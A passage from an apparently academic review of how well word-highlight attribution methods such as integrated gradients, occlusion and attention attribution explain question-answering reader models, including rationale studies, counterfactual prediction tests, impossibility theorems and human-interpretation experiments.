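| BERT-medium | 81.8% | 36.4% | 82.2% | 42.0% |
| BERT-small | 83.3% | 33.3% | 86.3% | 16.3% |

The paper defines the score as a share of all the questions, but these figures can't have been calculated that way, because BERT-small has a coreference score of 83.3% and an F1 of only 29.4 on the changed passages. The figures must be shares of the pairs that the reader answered correctly. This means that BERT-small's coreference figures come from at most 29 pairs and RoBERTa's from at most 70, and that each reader is scored on a different set of questions.

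The small readers appear to use the right words more than the large ones when judged by integrated gradients, but less when judged by occlusion. A person choosing a reader by its integrated gradients highlights would pick BERT-small, which has the lowest F1 score in every column of the earlier table.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations. Integrated gradients may not capture how the readers work, or the method may be faithful, in which case a strong response to the comparison word may be a weakness. "Earlier", "first" and "older" are 2.1 times as frequent in the training questions as all the other comparison words, and BERT-small may rely on them too heavily.

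The comparison results somewhat support the first explanation, at least for the large readers. In every pair counted, the reader changed its answer correctly when the comparison word changed, so the word mattered. A faithful method should nearly always score it above "which" and "or". For RoBERTa, integrated gradients did so in only 33.8% of pairs and occlusion in 67.0%. Some of these misses may be due to the t-test, which can't detect much when one group contains a single word. But a person who saw no colour on "earlier" and concluded that RoBERTa had ignored it would have been wrong.

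Occlusion can also miss words that affect the answer, which may explain its 16.3% for BERT-small. If the mask token replaces "earlier", the reader may behave as if the missing word were a common one such as "earlier" and give the same answer. Replacing "earlier" with "later" can change the answer.

### Rationales that stop at the answer

Instead of choosing the important words by rule, researchers can ask people to mark them. Ramnath and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, compared such human rationales with rationales from four SQuAD readers: BERT and the older BiDAF, DCN and QANet. Their program extracts a reader's rationale from the passage in three steps:

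1. It computes integrated gradients for every passage word from a baseline of zero vectors, and takes the length of each word's result.
2. It blanks out the highest-scored word and runs the reader again.
3. It continues down the ranking until the reader gives a wrong answer. The words it has blanked out are the rationale.

On average, BERT's answer changed after the program had removed 7.2% of the passage, compared with 21.5% for DCN. Ramnath and colleagues treat a small share as a sign that the method has found the words the reader relies on. But an extractive reader can hardly choose "Nobel Prize" once those words have been removed. Any ranking that puts the answer first will do well on this measure, even if it reveals nothing about how the reader found the answer.

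Two annotators created the human rationales by marking the important words for 500 questions, and were told not to mark only the answer. They resolved the disagreements they could, and Ramnath and colleagues dropped the questions on which the annotators still disagreed. Precision is the share of the reader model's rationale that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' words that the model's rationale contains.

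| Reader | Precision | Recall | Precision without the answer | Recall without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9% | 17.5% | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| BiDAF | 85.8% | 19.8% | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| DCN | 65.1% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 14.4% |
| QANet | 83.1% | 19.6% | 28.3% | 8.2% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, with precision of 40–80% and recall of 6–19%, and doesn't explain the difference. According to the text, precision falls by 10–20% without the answer, but the table shows drops of 42 to 72 percentage points. If the table is right, most of the agreement between the readers and the annotators comes from the answer.

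One question asks what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of. The human rationale has seven content words: "Maria", "Curie", "first", "female", "recipient", "Nobel" and "Prize". BERT's rationale contains only the answer, "Nobel Prize", so its precision is 100% and its recall is 29% (two of the seven words). DCN's rationale includes "Maria" and "female" but also the irrelevant words "most famous people born".

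The program stops as soon as the answer changes, while the annotators marked every word they thought important. The two lists would therefore differ in length even if the reader model worked exactly as a person does, so the low recall doesn't show that the models didn't use the other words.

### When the reader and the person choose different words

Extra words aren't necessarily mistakes either. Another question asks what colour pants the Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, and the passage mentions "road white jerseys with matching white pants". DCN's rationale included "white jerseys", which Ramnath and colleagues take as a sign that its reasoning wasn't entirely correct. But a person could work out the colour of the pants from "white jerseys" and "matching". DCN may have used words that were sufficient, though the annotators didn't need them.

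Ray Choudhury and colleagues allow for this in principle. In their example, a system predicts health outcomes from unknown drug interactions, which experts could accept as a valid basis once they learned of them. That system would still score lower when judged against a list of words fixed in advance.

People also disagree about which words matter. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Three annotators who marked words in posts labelled for hate speech reached only 0.46. Two people who checked words a language model had marked in film reviews reached 0.84. Neither task is question answering, but we can't expect a reader model to match a human rationale more closely than another person would.

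The words that satisfy a person are also not always enough for a model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) gave text classifiers only the words in human rationales and compared their confidence in the correct label with their confidence on the full text. Across the tasks, BERT tended to be more confident with the full text, and the newer ModernBERT with the rationale alone. How well a rationale describes what a model needs can therefore depend on the model, although models may also behave oddly when texts are reduced to a few words.

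### Training a reader to produce the desired highlights

If highlights don't match the words that people consider important, researchers can train the model until they do. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_i \max\left(0,\; -Z_i \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,j}}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction, $x_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the vector of word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z_i$ is 1 for words that should support the prediction and 0 for the rest. For each word with $Z_i = 1$, the program sums the gradient over the word's vector and penalises the model if the sum is negative.

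A positive sum doesn't guarantee that the word supports the prediction. Suppose a word has the vector $(1, -1)$ and the gradient is $(3, 5)$. The gradient's components sum to 8, so there is no penalty. But gradient times input is $3 - 5 = -2$, so the word counts against the prediction. The penalty also doesn't require marked words to score higher than unmarked ones.

Ghaeini and colleagues tested the method on small convolutional networks. In the two question-answering tasks, the network receives a sentence from a children's book and a query with a blank, and predicts whether the sentence contains the missing word. A program, rather than a human annotator, marked the correct answer wherever it appeared in these sentences.

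| Measure | Names, before | Names, after | Common nouns, before | Common nouns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words with a positive gradient sum | 52.3% | 98.2% | 47.8% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 76.5% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| Fall in correct "yes" answers after removing marked words | 60.4% | 61.8% | 57.4% | 60.4% |

"Before" means a network trained in the ordinary way. Its gradient sums were positive about half the time, as they would be if their signs were random, yet removing the marked words already made it lose about 60% of its correct "yes" answers. The network therefore relied heavily on those words even though the highlights didn't show it. The new training made the highlights almost perfect but made the networks only slightly more sensitive to losing the words. On two tasks that involve finding events in sentences, sensitivity rose by 4 and 8 percentage points.

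Once a model has been trained to produce certain highlights, their presence is evidence that the training worked. It is only weak evidence that the model reads carefully, because the model could have learned to satisfy the penalty without changing how it answers. Wang and colleagues showed that merging a second network into a model can make its gradients misleading without affecting its predictions, including in question answering.

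*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) takes a more hopeful view, claiming that training on gradients "actually changes why our model makes predictions". It bases this on training data with misleading cues that would fool any model trained only to be correct. If a model trained on its gradients avoids those cues and does better on data without them, its reasons have probably changed. But that evidence comes from the model's answers on new data, and would be just as good if nobody looked at the highlights.

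Such gains are not reliable. Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models to direct their attention weights toward human rationales. This could improve classification on topics not in the training data, notably for BERT, but the results varied with the task and the model.

### A newer test with known sources

Ray Choudhury and Augenstein later worked on a test that doesn't depend on people's ideas about which words matter. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) starts with a passage that contradicts what the model already knows. For example, one passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, and one that answers "Newport" relied on its memory.

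The five language models tested had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which makes them larger than the BERT readers but still small by current standards. When a single contradictory passage supplied the answer, integrated gradients typically ranked the answer word about third, and occlusion ranked it about sixth. Integrated gradients does reasonably well at finding the answer in the passage.

Integrated gradients does much worse at showing whether the model used the passage at all. Sun and colleagues measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about where the answer came from. Integrated gradients reduced it by only about 9%, compared with about 20% for occlusion, whose results varied widely between models and datasets. The answer word can evidently get a high score whether or not the model copied it, so a highlighted "Ankara" doesn't prove that the answer came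 from the passage.

Part of the weakness may come from how Sun and colleagues ran the method. They used 10 steps between the baseline and the real input, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300. They also used a padding baseline, and other baselines might have given different scores.

When the model was given two passages, both integrated gradients and occlusion tended to give higher scores to the one nearer the question, even when the answer came from the other. Sun and colleagues also examined 200 cases in which the model copied its answer from the passage but the five highest-scored words did not include it. The highlighted words were often words such as "The", names next to the answer, or the question's own "What" or "Who".

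## Predicting a reader's behaviour on changed passages from its highlights

People often take a coloured word to mean that changing it might change the answer. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested whether attributions support this inference.

The first example comes from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The reader model has to decide whether two films are both documentaries, and correctly answers "yes". Integrated gradients and DiffMask both give high scores to the word "documentary" in the description of each film. Anyone looking at these highlights would probably conclude that the model checked both genres.

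Ye and colleagues then replaced one "documentary" with "romance", then the other, then both. The correct answer was "no" in all three cases, but the reader kept answering "yes". A third set of highlights, from Ye and colleagues' own method, had put the weight on links with the question and very little on "documentary". These highlights looked less sensible than the other two sets, but they were a better guide to what the reader would do.

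### From a hypothesis to a prediction

The general procedure has three steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the reader, for example that it compares the two properties named in the passage.
2. Write counterfactuals that test the hypothesis, run the reader on them, and record whether its answer changes.
3. Go back to the original example and add up the attributions of the words that the hypothesis is about. Compare the total with a threshold to predict whether the answer changes.

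The prediction in step 3 uses only the attributions for the original example. Ye and colleagues call the share of correct predictions "simulation accuracy". A simple program makes the predictions, so the test measures how much information the attributions contain and doesn't show what people would conclude from them.

The counterfactuals are meant to be passages that the reader could plausibly be given in use, unlike the unnatural inputs of deletion tests. Some are less realistic than others, though. One of the two films is apparently about smoking, and Ye and colleagues concede that a romance on that subject is unlikely.

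They applied the procedure to three kinds of question, using readers based on RoBERTa.

A typical yes/no question is "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passage describes one astronaut as German and the other as French, and the counterfactuals put each of these words in each of the two places, making four versions including the original. Ye and colleagues looked through 61 questions and kept 50, skipping those whose passages have no explicit word for the property, such as one about whether two places are coastal cities. The hypothesis is that the reader compares the properties, and a high total highlight score on the property words predicts that its answer will change.

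The reader changed its answer in at least one version for 52% of the questions. For the other 48%, it gave the same answer however the passage described the two properties, so the documentaries were not unusual. Even the 52% may overstate how often the reader read carefully, because it includes questions where the reader changed its answer in the wrong version.

**Bridge questions** have a main part and a part that identifies whom or what the main part is about. For example, one asks what government position a woman held, and the rest of the question identifies the woman. A reader that takes a shortcut looks for any government position. To detect this, two of the researchers each wrote, for each of 50 questions, a sentence that answers only the main part. In the example, adding that Hillary Clinton had served as secretary of state changed the reader's answer. The added sentences changed the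 reader's answers on 56% of the questions. For these questions, the score is the main part's share of the attribution for the whole question, and a high share predicts that an added sentence will change the reader's answer.

The third set, Adversarial SQuAD, has 276 questions whose passages include misleading sentences added by Jia and Liang. Ye and colleagues kept only questions with more than three valid attacks and summed the attributions of the names and numbers in each question. They assumed that a reader that uses these words can tell the added sentence from the real answer, so a high total predicts that the reader will resist every attack.

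### Why one score per word is too little

A question word such as "both" matters mainly because it leads the reader to compare two words in the passage. One score per word can show that "both" and "documentary" mattered, but not whether the reader compared the two genres or responded to each word separately.

Three toy readers illustrate the problem. Each outputs 1 for the answer "yes" on the original passage and 0 when blanks replace both genre words. The attributions come from integrated gradients with the blanks as the baseline input, and the output rises smoothly as the genre words replace the blanks.

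| What the toy reader needs for "yes" | Score of each "documentary" | Output with one "romance" | Output with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Documentary" in both places | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Documentary" in at least one place | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Any genre word in both places | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first reader's output along the path is $d_1 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ measure how far each word has moved from the blank. The gradient with respect to $d_1$ is $d_2$, which averages 0.5 as both go from 0 to 1. The second reader, which is the earlier toy reader without its hint, outputs $\min(1, d_1 + d_2)$. The third behaves exactly like the first between "blank" and "documentary" and differs only in how it treats "romance".

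The first two readers get the same scores although they combine the words differently. The third reader shows a different problem, which comes from the baseline. Integrated gradients compares "documentary" with a blank, but the person looking at the highlights wants to compare it with "romance". The real reader may have behaved like the third one, requiring a genre in each description but not a particular one. Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation, but replacing both genre words with the mask token would be an easy first test.

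### Scores for attention links

Pairwise attribution gives a score to each pair of words. One way to obtain such scores is to explain the reader's attention links instead of its input words. Each attention weight $A_{ij}$ is a link from position $j$ to position $i$ in one layer. The weight itself is an unreliable measure of importance, so Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to it:

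$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by its own integral. At $\alpha = 0$, all the weights are zero, so no word receives anything from any other. As $\alpha$ rises to 1, the weights return to their actual values. A link gets a high score if its weight is substantial and changing that weight affects the output as $\alpha$ rises. This is a gradient-based method like those for single words, with "no attention" as the baseline input.

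In an example from Hao and colleagues, BERT classifies two sentences as contradictory. The marker that separates the sentences receives a lot of attention but little attribution. The highest attributions go to the links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. To check the scores, Hao and colleagues removed the two heads, or sets of attention weights, with the highest attributions in each layer, and accuracy fell sharply. Removing heads chosen by their average attention weight reduced accuracy less. This supports the method on sentence classification, though it tests whole heads and not the individual links that a person would look at.

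Ye and colleagues describe the method as changing the attention weights in all layers at once, which they see as a flaw. A later layer's attention weights normally depend on the earlier layers' output. If the program sets every layer's weights directly, an earlier link can no longer influence the later weights, so the gradient misses that part of the link's effect.

Suppose the output equals the weight $a_2$ of one link in layer 2, and the network computes $a_2$ by copying the weight $a_1$ of a link in layer 1. Both weights are 1. If the program sets both weights directly, changing $a_1$ doesn't affect the output, so $a_1$ gets a score of 0 and $a_2$ gets a score of 1. But without the first link, the network would have copied a 0 into $a_2$, and the output would have been 0.

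Their alternative, layer-wise attention attribution, changes the weights in one layer at a time and lets the network compute the rest as usual:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/l}(\alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F_{/l}$ is the output when the program intervenes only in layer $l$. In the two-link example, both links now get a score of 1. The score for a pair of words is the sum over all heads and layers.

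With this repair, the scores within a layer still add up to the change in the output when that layer's attention is switched off, but the scores from all the layers together can add up to more than the whole output. In the example, two scores of 1 add up to 2, while the output is only 1. The totals therefore indicate relative importance rather than shares of the output.

### How well the scores predicted changed answers

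The table gives simulation accuracy, with the number of original examples in brackets. The majority guess always predicts the more common outcome, and the confidence row uses the reader's confidence in its original answer as the score.

| Basis of the prediction | Yes/no (50) | Bridge (50) | Adversarial SQuAD (276) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 52% | 56% | 52.1% |
| Reader's confidence | 64% | 66% | 58.3% |
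| Integrated gradients | 72% | 72% | 61.6% |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84% | 78% | 70.0% |

Attributions from a single passage thus give some information about how the reader will behave on other versions of it. For the yes/no questions, layer-wise attribution predicted this behaviour correctly in 42 of 50 cases and integrated gradients in 36. For the bridge questions, layer-wise attribution led by only three cases. Ye and colleagues found their method's advantage over integrated gradients statistically significant for the yes/no questions and adversarial SQuAD, but not for the bridge questions.

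All of these accuracies are somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the best accuracy on the same examples they used to measure it. They also report the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random example of one outcome above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 50%. On the yes/no questions, the reader's confidence has an AUC of 49.8%, no better than chance, but the best threshold still gives it an accuracy of 64%.

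Integrated gradients has an AUC of 75.2% on the same questions and layer-wise attribution has 87.9%, so their success doesn't come only from the choice of threshold. On adversarial SQuAD, their AUCs are 61.1% and 72.1%. Using the method on new questions would require fixing the threshold beforehand, and Ye and colleagues don't report how well that works.

On adversarial SQuAD, integrated gradients does about as well here as in Mudrakarta and colleagues' rule about missing question words. But the two tests used different reader models, and the earlier rule also used the wording of the attack. Both results suggest that integrated gradients is modestly better than guessing at predicting which questions a model will stop answering correctly when a sentence is added to the passage.

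Methods that don't use gradients did as well or better. LIME runs the reader on many copies of the input with parts removed and fits a linear model to the outputs. It reached 72% on the yes/no questions, 74% on the bridge questions and 67.7% on adversarial SQuAD. SHAP, which also uses altered copies but weights them differently, was within two points of LIME on all three.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise attributions suit reading better than scores for single words, but the results support this less clearly than the table suggests. Working with pairs is evidently not enough. On the yes/no questions, the original form of attention attribution, which changes all the layers at once, reached only 66%, below integrated gradients. Archipelago, a pairwise method that blanks out most of the input, reached 56%.

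The test also discards most of the pairwise information. To predict whether the answer to a yes/no question will change, the program adds up every link that touches a property word, whatever is at the other end, which gives something close to a single score for that word. So the 84% shows that layer-wise attribution is good at measuring how much a word matters to this reader, but it doesn't show that a viewer can trust a particular line drawn between two words.

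When Ye and colleagues reordered the paragraphs of a passage, the reader often changed its answer, and they found no way to predict this from any method's attributions. They suspect that the reader had learned to favour certain positions, since the answer tends to be in the first paragraph. Every word in the reordered passage was also in the original, so no prediction could be based on a word's score. They give no figures for this experiment. Coloured words draw the attention of a person inspecting a reader by eye to wording, even when the fault lies in something else.

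### Whole sentences and newer models

A more recent paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), suggests that single words are also a poor unit of explanation for language models that act as readers. The study used three reader models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of SQuAD 2 questions, each pair about the same passage. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, saw the reader's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation of that answer, and had to predict the reader's answer to the second.

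The explanations came from a method that perturbs the input, not from gradients. A template turned the highest-scored part of the input into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". With the top sentence, the share of exact predictions rose by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reader model. With the top word or short span, it changed by between −1.1 and 0.6 points.

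This study changes the question but not the passage, so it doesn't show how well sentence scores would predict the effect of editing a passage. Predictions can also improve because an explanation helps with the passage, rather than because it gives information about the reader. Hong and Roth tested this for another kind of explanation, the reader's own step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit had little to do with which model was answering.

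### The impossibility theorems

However good an attribution method is on a particular reader, there are limits to what its scores can guarantee. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems cover methods with two properties:

- Completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
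- Linearity, which means that if a model's output is the sum of several functions, its scores are the sums of the scores for those functions.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems do not apply to the vanilla gradient, LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

The theorems also assume that the model belongs to a moderately rich class. Roughly, the class must contain models that behave differently near a given input and compensate for the difference elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

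A model with a single input number is enough to show the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input be 1, and consider two models:

$$F_A(x) = x, \qquad F_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Completeness therefore requires a score of 1 for each, since the score depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path. But if the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.8.

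Any rule that uses the score to predict whether the output will rise must predict a rise with the same probability $p$ for both models. It is right about the first with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1 - p$, so its average accuracy is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, replacing $F_A$ with $F_B$ for one input doesn't change the scores of the others.

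Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to several tasks that people hope to do with attributions, including describing how a model responds to changes near a given input, finding out whether it depends on a feature it should ignore, and telling a person which change would lead to a different decision. The preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), extends the theorems to groups of features, so they still apply when the scores of several words are added up, as Ye and colleagues do with the two property words.

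The three toy readers all give each "documentary" a score of 0.5, so a person who sees only the scores cannot tell which reader will change its answer.

This argument does not apply to the plain gradient. At the input 1, the slope is 1 for $F_A$ and −2 for $F_B$, so the gradient, if it keeps its sign, correctly indicates which output will rise. But the slope at one point gives little information about how the function behaves further away. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for models of tabular data.

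One way to define an informative explanation starts with all the functions the model could be, given its output on one input. The explanation is informative if the functions that also match it form a less complex set, where complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. For differentiable functions in general, the gradient at a single point is not informative, because a function can have that gradient there and do almost anything elsewhere. Gradients become informative when the function is known to have low slopes and curvature.

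A standard bound from calculus shows why curvature matters. If the second derivative of $F$ is never larger than $M$ in absolute value, then

$$\big| F(x+h) - F(x) - F'(x)\,h \big| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M h^2$$

With a slope of 1 and a curvature bound of $M = 2$, a step of 0.1 raises the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. A step of 2 can change it by anywhere from −2 to 6, so the slope no longer determines whether the output rises or falls. Replacing "documentary" with "romance" is a jump between two word vectors, not a tiny step, and nobody has supplied a useful bound on the curvature of a reader such as RoBERTa.

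### Why the scores could still predict something

The theorems are compatible with a simulation accuracy of 72% for integrated gradients, because they concern the worst case over a whole class of models. The class includes functions like $F_B$, which reverse direction just before the real input, whether or not training would ever produce them. Ye and colleagues tested one trained reader on HotpotQA and one on SQuAD. In trained readers, a word that matters a great deal compared with a blank may often also matter compared with another word. If so, integrated gradients will predict some of their behaviour. According to the preprint, structure in the data or from training may make attributions useful in practice. Its experiments use tabular data and images, so they don't show how much of this structure readers have.

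The theorems also do not directly cover layer-wise attention attribution, which scores links inside the network rather than input words. However, its 84% figure was observed on one reader and comes with no guarantee.

Ye and colleagues also used the reader's actual answers to the counterfactuals to choose the thresholds. They couldn't have determined from the scores alone whether a given total was high enough for the answer to change. A different reader might need a different threshold, or its scores might not predict its answers at all, and the only way to find out is to run it on counterfactuals. The risk that scores won't predict answers is greater with models like those of Wang and colleagues, which were built to have misleading gradients with almost no change to their answers.

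Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which behaviour matters, then observing it directly by querying the model repeatedly. For the two documentaries, this took three more runs of the reader. Integrated gradients takes more computation, and its highlights pointed to the wrong conclusion. Attributions can still help earlier, when someone has to decide which of a passage's several hundred words to change first.

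## How people read the highlights

Ye and colleagues had a program add up attributions and predict from the total whether a reader model's answer would change. People instead look at the colours with some idea of what the answer ought to be, which can lead them to a false conclusion even when the attributions are correct. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested how such expectations affect people who use vanilla gradients and integrated gradients to understand reader models.

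### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by what one already believes instead of by its logic. Psychologists study it with short arguments, such as "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly." This argument is valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

The bias can distort the results of experiments on highlights. A common test shows people a question, a passage and some highlights, and asks them to predict the reader's answer. If the reader is usually right, participants can ignore the highlights, answer the question themselves and still predict well. The experimenter then wrongly attributes their accuracy to the highlights. González and colleagues expect this to be common in studies with crowdworkers, because crowdworkers earn more by working fast and people under time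 pressure rely more on their beliefs.

### Predicting the reader's answer

To control for the bias, González and colleagues included a model trained to give answers no sensible person would give. They trained one BERT model on SQuAD 2 in the usual way, and it answered about 75% of the test questions correctly. They trained another to take the last word of the question and return its first occurrence in the passage. For a question asking when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the rule gives "recorded". This second model answered about 15% of the questions correctly.

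They also ran both reader models on passages containing Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, which mislead models more than people. If a model takes its answer from the distractor but a participant predicts that it will answer correctly, the participant is probably relying on their own belief about the correct answer.

Each of the 123 crowdworkers was given 35 questions and marked the span they expected the reader model to return for each one. After each prediction they saw the model's answer, so they could learn how it tended to respond. Some participants saw no highlights. The others saw highlights on the ten tokens with the highest attributions for the start of the answer and the ten with the highest for the end. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the model's answer, with the share that matched the correct answer in brackets.

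| Reader and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Vanilla gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reader, ordinary passages | 45% (46%) | 84% (88%) | 79% (81%) |
| Accurate reader, distractors | 38% (48%) | 52% (35%) | 49% (60%) |
| Rule-following reader, ordinary passages | 16% (48%) | 58% (22%) | 69% (6%) |
| Rule-following reader, distractors | 12% (34%) | 63% (18%) | 72% (15%) |

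The highlights helped participants predict the reader's answers. Participants without them never worked out the rule, although they saw the reader's answer after every question, and they gave the correct answer about three times as often as the reader's answer. With highlights, participants correctly predicted the rule-following reader's answers 58% to 72% of the time. People can evidently use gradient highlights to correct a false belief about how a reader behaves.

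Which method helped people more depended on the reader model. With the accurate model and ordinary passages, the usual set-up in earlier studies, integrated gradients led by 5 percentage points. With the rule-following model, the vanilla gradient led by 11 points on ordinary passages and 9 on passages with distractors. The usual test alone would therefore have favoured integrated gradients, even though they were worse at revealing strange behaviour.

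The usual test is also the least informative of the four. A participant who ignored the highlights and answered every question correctly would match the accurate reader about 75% of the time, so the highlights can account for only a small part of the 79% and 84% scores. The same strategy would match the rule-following reader only about 15% of the time. Participants' own beliefs about the correct answer also remained a strong influence in one condition with highlights. When the accurate reader faced distractors, participants shown vanilla gradients gave the correct answer 60% of the time and the reader's answer 49% of the time.

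However, the reversal in the ranking is less certain than it looks. González and colleagues discarded each participant's first 15 answers as training, and they seem to have chosen that number after noticing that accuracy rose around then. Their appendix gives the results for all 35 answers from each participant.

| Reader and passages | Integrated gradients, all answers | Vanilla gradient, all answers |
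|---|---|---|
| Accurate reader, ordinary passages | 71% | 82% |
| Accurate reader, distractors | 46% | 57% |
| Rule-following reader, ordinary passages | 34% | 64% |
| Rule-following reader, distractors | 36% | 63% |

Here the vanilla gradient leads in every row, so the ranking doesn't reverse. Only its advantage with the rule-following reader holds in both analyses. Participants also seem to have needed more practice with integrated gradients, whose scores rise in every row when the early answers are left out. Leaving out those answers lowers the vanilla gradient's scores for the accurate reader.

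The groups were also small, with about ten people behind each percentage if the 123 participants were spread evenly over the twelve conditions. The significance tests compared averages for each question, so they don't fully account for differences between groups of people. The group without highlights may have been unusually weak or discouraged, since it gave the correct answer only 46% of the time for the accurate reader on ordinary passages. González and colleagues suggest that these participants came to expect mistakes without knowing when they would occur.

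The coloured words can also include the answer itself. Participants could then predict the answer by picking a likely span from the coloured words, without understanding why the reader model chose it. González and colleagues limited the colour to a fixed number of tokens, which makes the two methods comparable but doesn't rule this out. Another group that saw colour only on the answer would have shown how much the other highlights added.

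### Choosing the better reader

In a second experiment, 48 crowdworkers saw highlights from two readers side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. One was always the accurate reader, and the other was either the rule-following reader or a smaller BERT model whose F1 score was about 20 points lower than the accurate reader's. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Comparison | Integrated gradients | Vanilla gradient |
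|---|---|---|
| Accurate and rule-following readers | 95% | 89% |
| Accurate and smaller readers | 52% | 85% |

Participants could identify the rule-following reader with either method, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. When both readers were reasonably sensible, people using integrated gradients did no better than guessing, while people using vanilla gradients still usually picked the better one. Participants also described how they thought the worse reader would fail. In the second comparison, about half of the comments on integrated gradients complained of irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15% for vanilla gradients.

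This is a test of plausibility, so it identifies the better reader only if that reader's highlights also look more sensible. González and colleagues leave open that integrated gradients may have been the more faithful method and that engineers could have made better use of it. But the result fits Ray Choudhury and colleagues' earlier finding that integrated gradients made their smallest and least accurate reader look the most careful. A non-expert using these highlights to choose between two decent readers would have chosen well only by luck.

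### How word length and other properties distort the colours

The experiments so far concern what people conclude about a model. People also make mistakes at an earlier step, when they judge from the colour how important a word was. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 crowdworkers each rated 150 coloured sentences from English reviews. For each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to a model that classifies sentiment.

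Schuff and colleagues used random colours because they wanted to know how people read colours regardless of the method that produced them. They repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, then with 60 people and colours that integrated gradients produced for a real sentiment model. None of the tasks was question answering.

People mostly read the colours as intended. Ratings rose with the strength of the colour over nearly the whole range, and colour had by far the strongest effect. But several properties that should make no difference also changed the ratings.

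| Property | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
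| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |

In English, importance ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, they rose up to about 15 letters and levelled off. Schuff and colleagues suspect that longer words seem more important at first because they have a larger coloured background. People also gave lower ratings to words in long sentences, and their ratings rose as the experiment went on.

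These effects are small compared with that of the colour itself. In the first experiment, the test statistic was 729 for colour and 4.2 for word length. Schuff and colleagues report the sizes on the internal scale of a statistical model, so readers can't tell from the results how many points a long word gains on the 7-point scale. On the model's scale, a German word in full capitals gained 1.91 over the same word in lower case, and one with only an initial capital gained 0.41.

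Participants gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, apparently because they would have used those words themselves, which looks like belief bias. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 and was unsure why it would matter. A person inspecting a reader model by eye might discount punctuation for the same reason, although De Cao and colleagues found signs that a SQuAD reader model uses it.

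Participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One wrote of a pale surname that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". Low scores are hard to tell apart from zero on a colour scale.

Schuff and colleagues then tried two other displays. One showed each score as a bar above the word, so every word had the same area for its score. This almost completely removed the effect of word length. Most of the other effects remained, including that of colour rank, which here means the height of a bar relative to its neighbours. The bars in Fast Forward Labs' blog post may therefore have been easier to read correctly than NeuralQA's coloured text, at least for words of different lengths.

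The other display used corrected colours. A statistical model fitted to the earlier ratings predicted which words people would overrate or underrate, and a program made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker. Ratings no longer drifted during the experiment, but word length now distorted them in a new way. The drift with ordinary colours wasn't significant in this experiment either, so the case for corrected colours is weaker than the case for bars.

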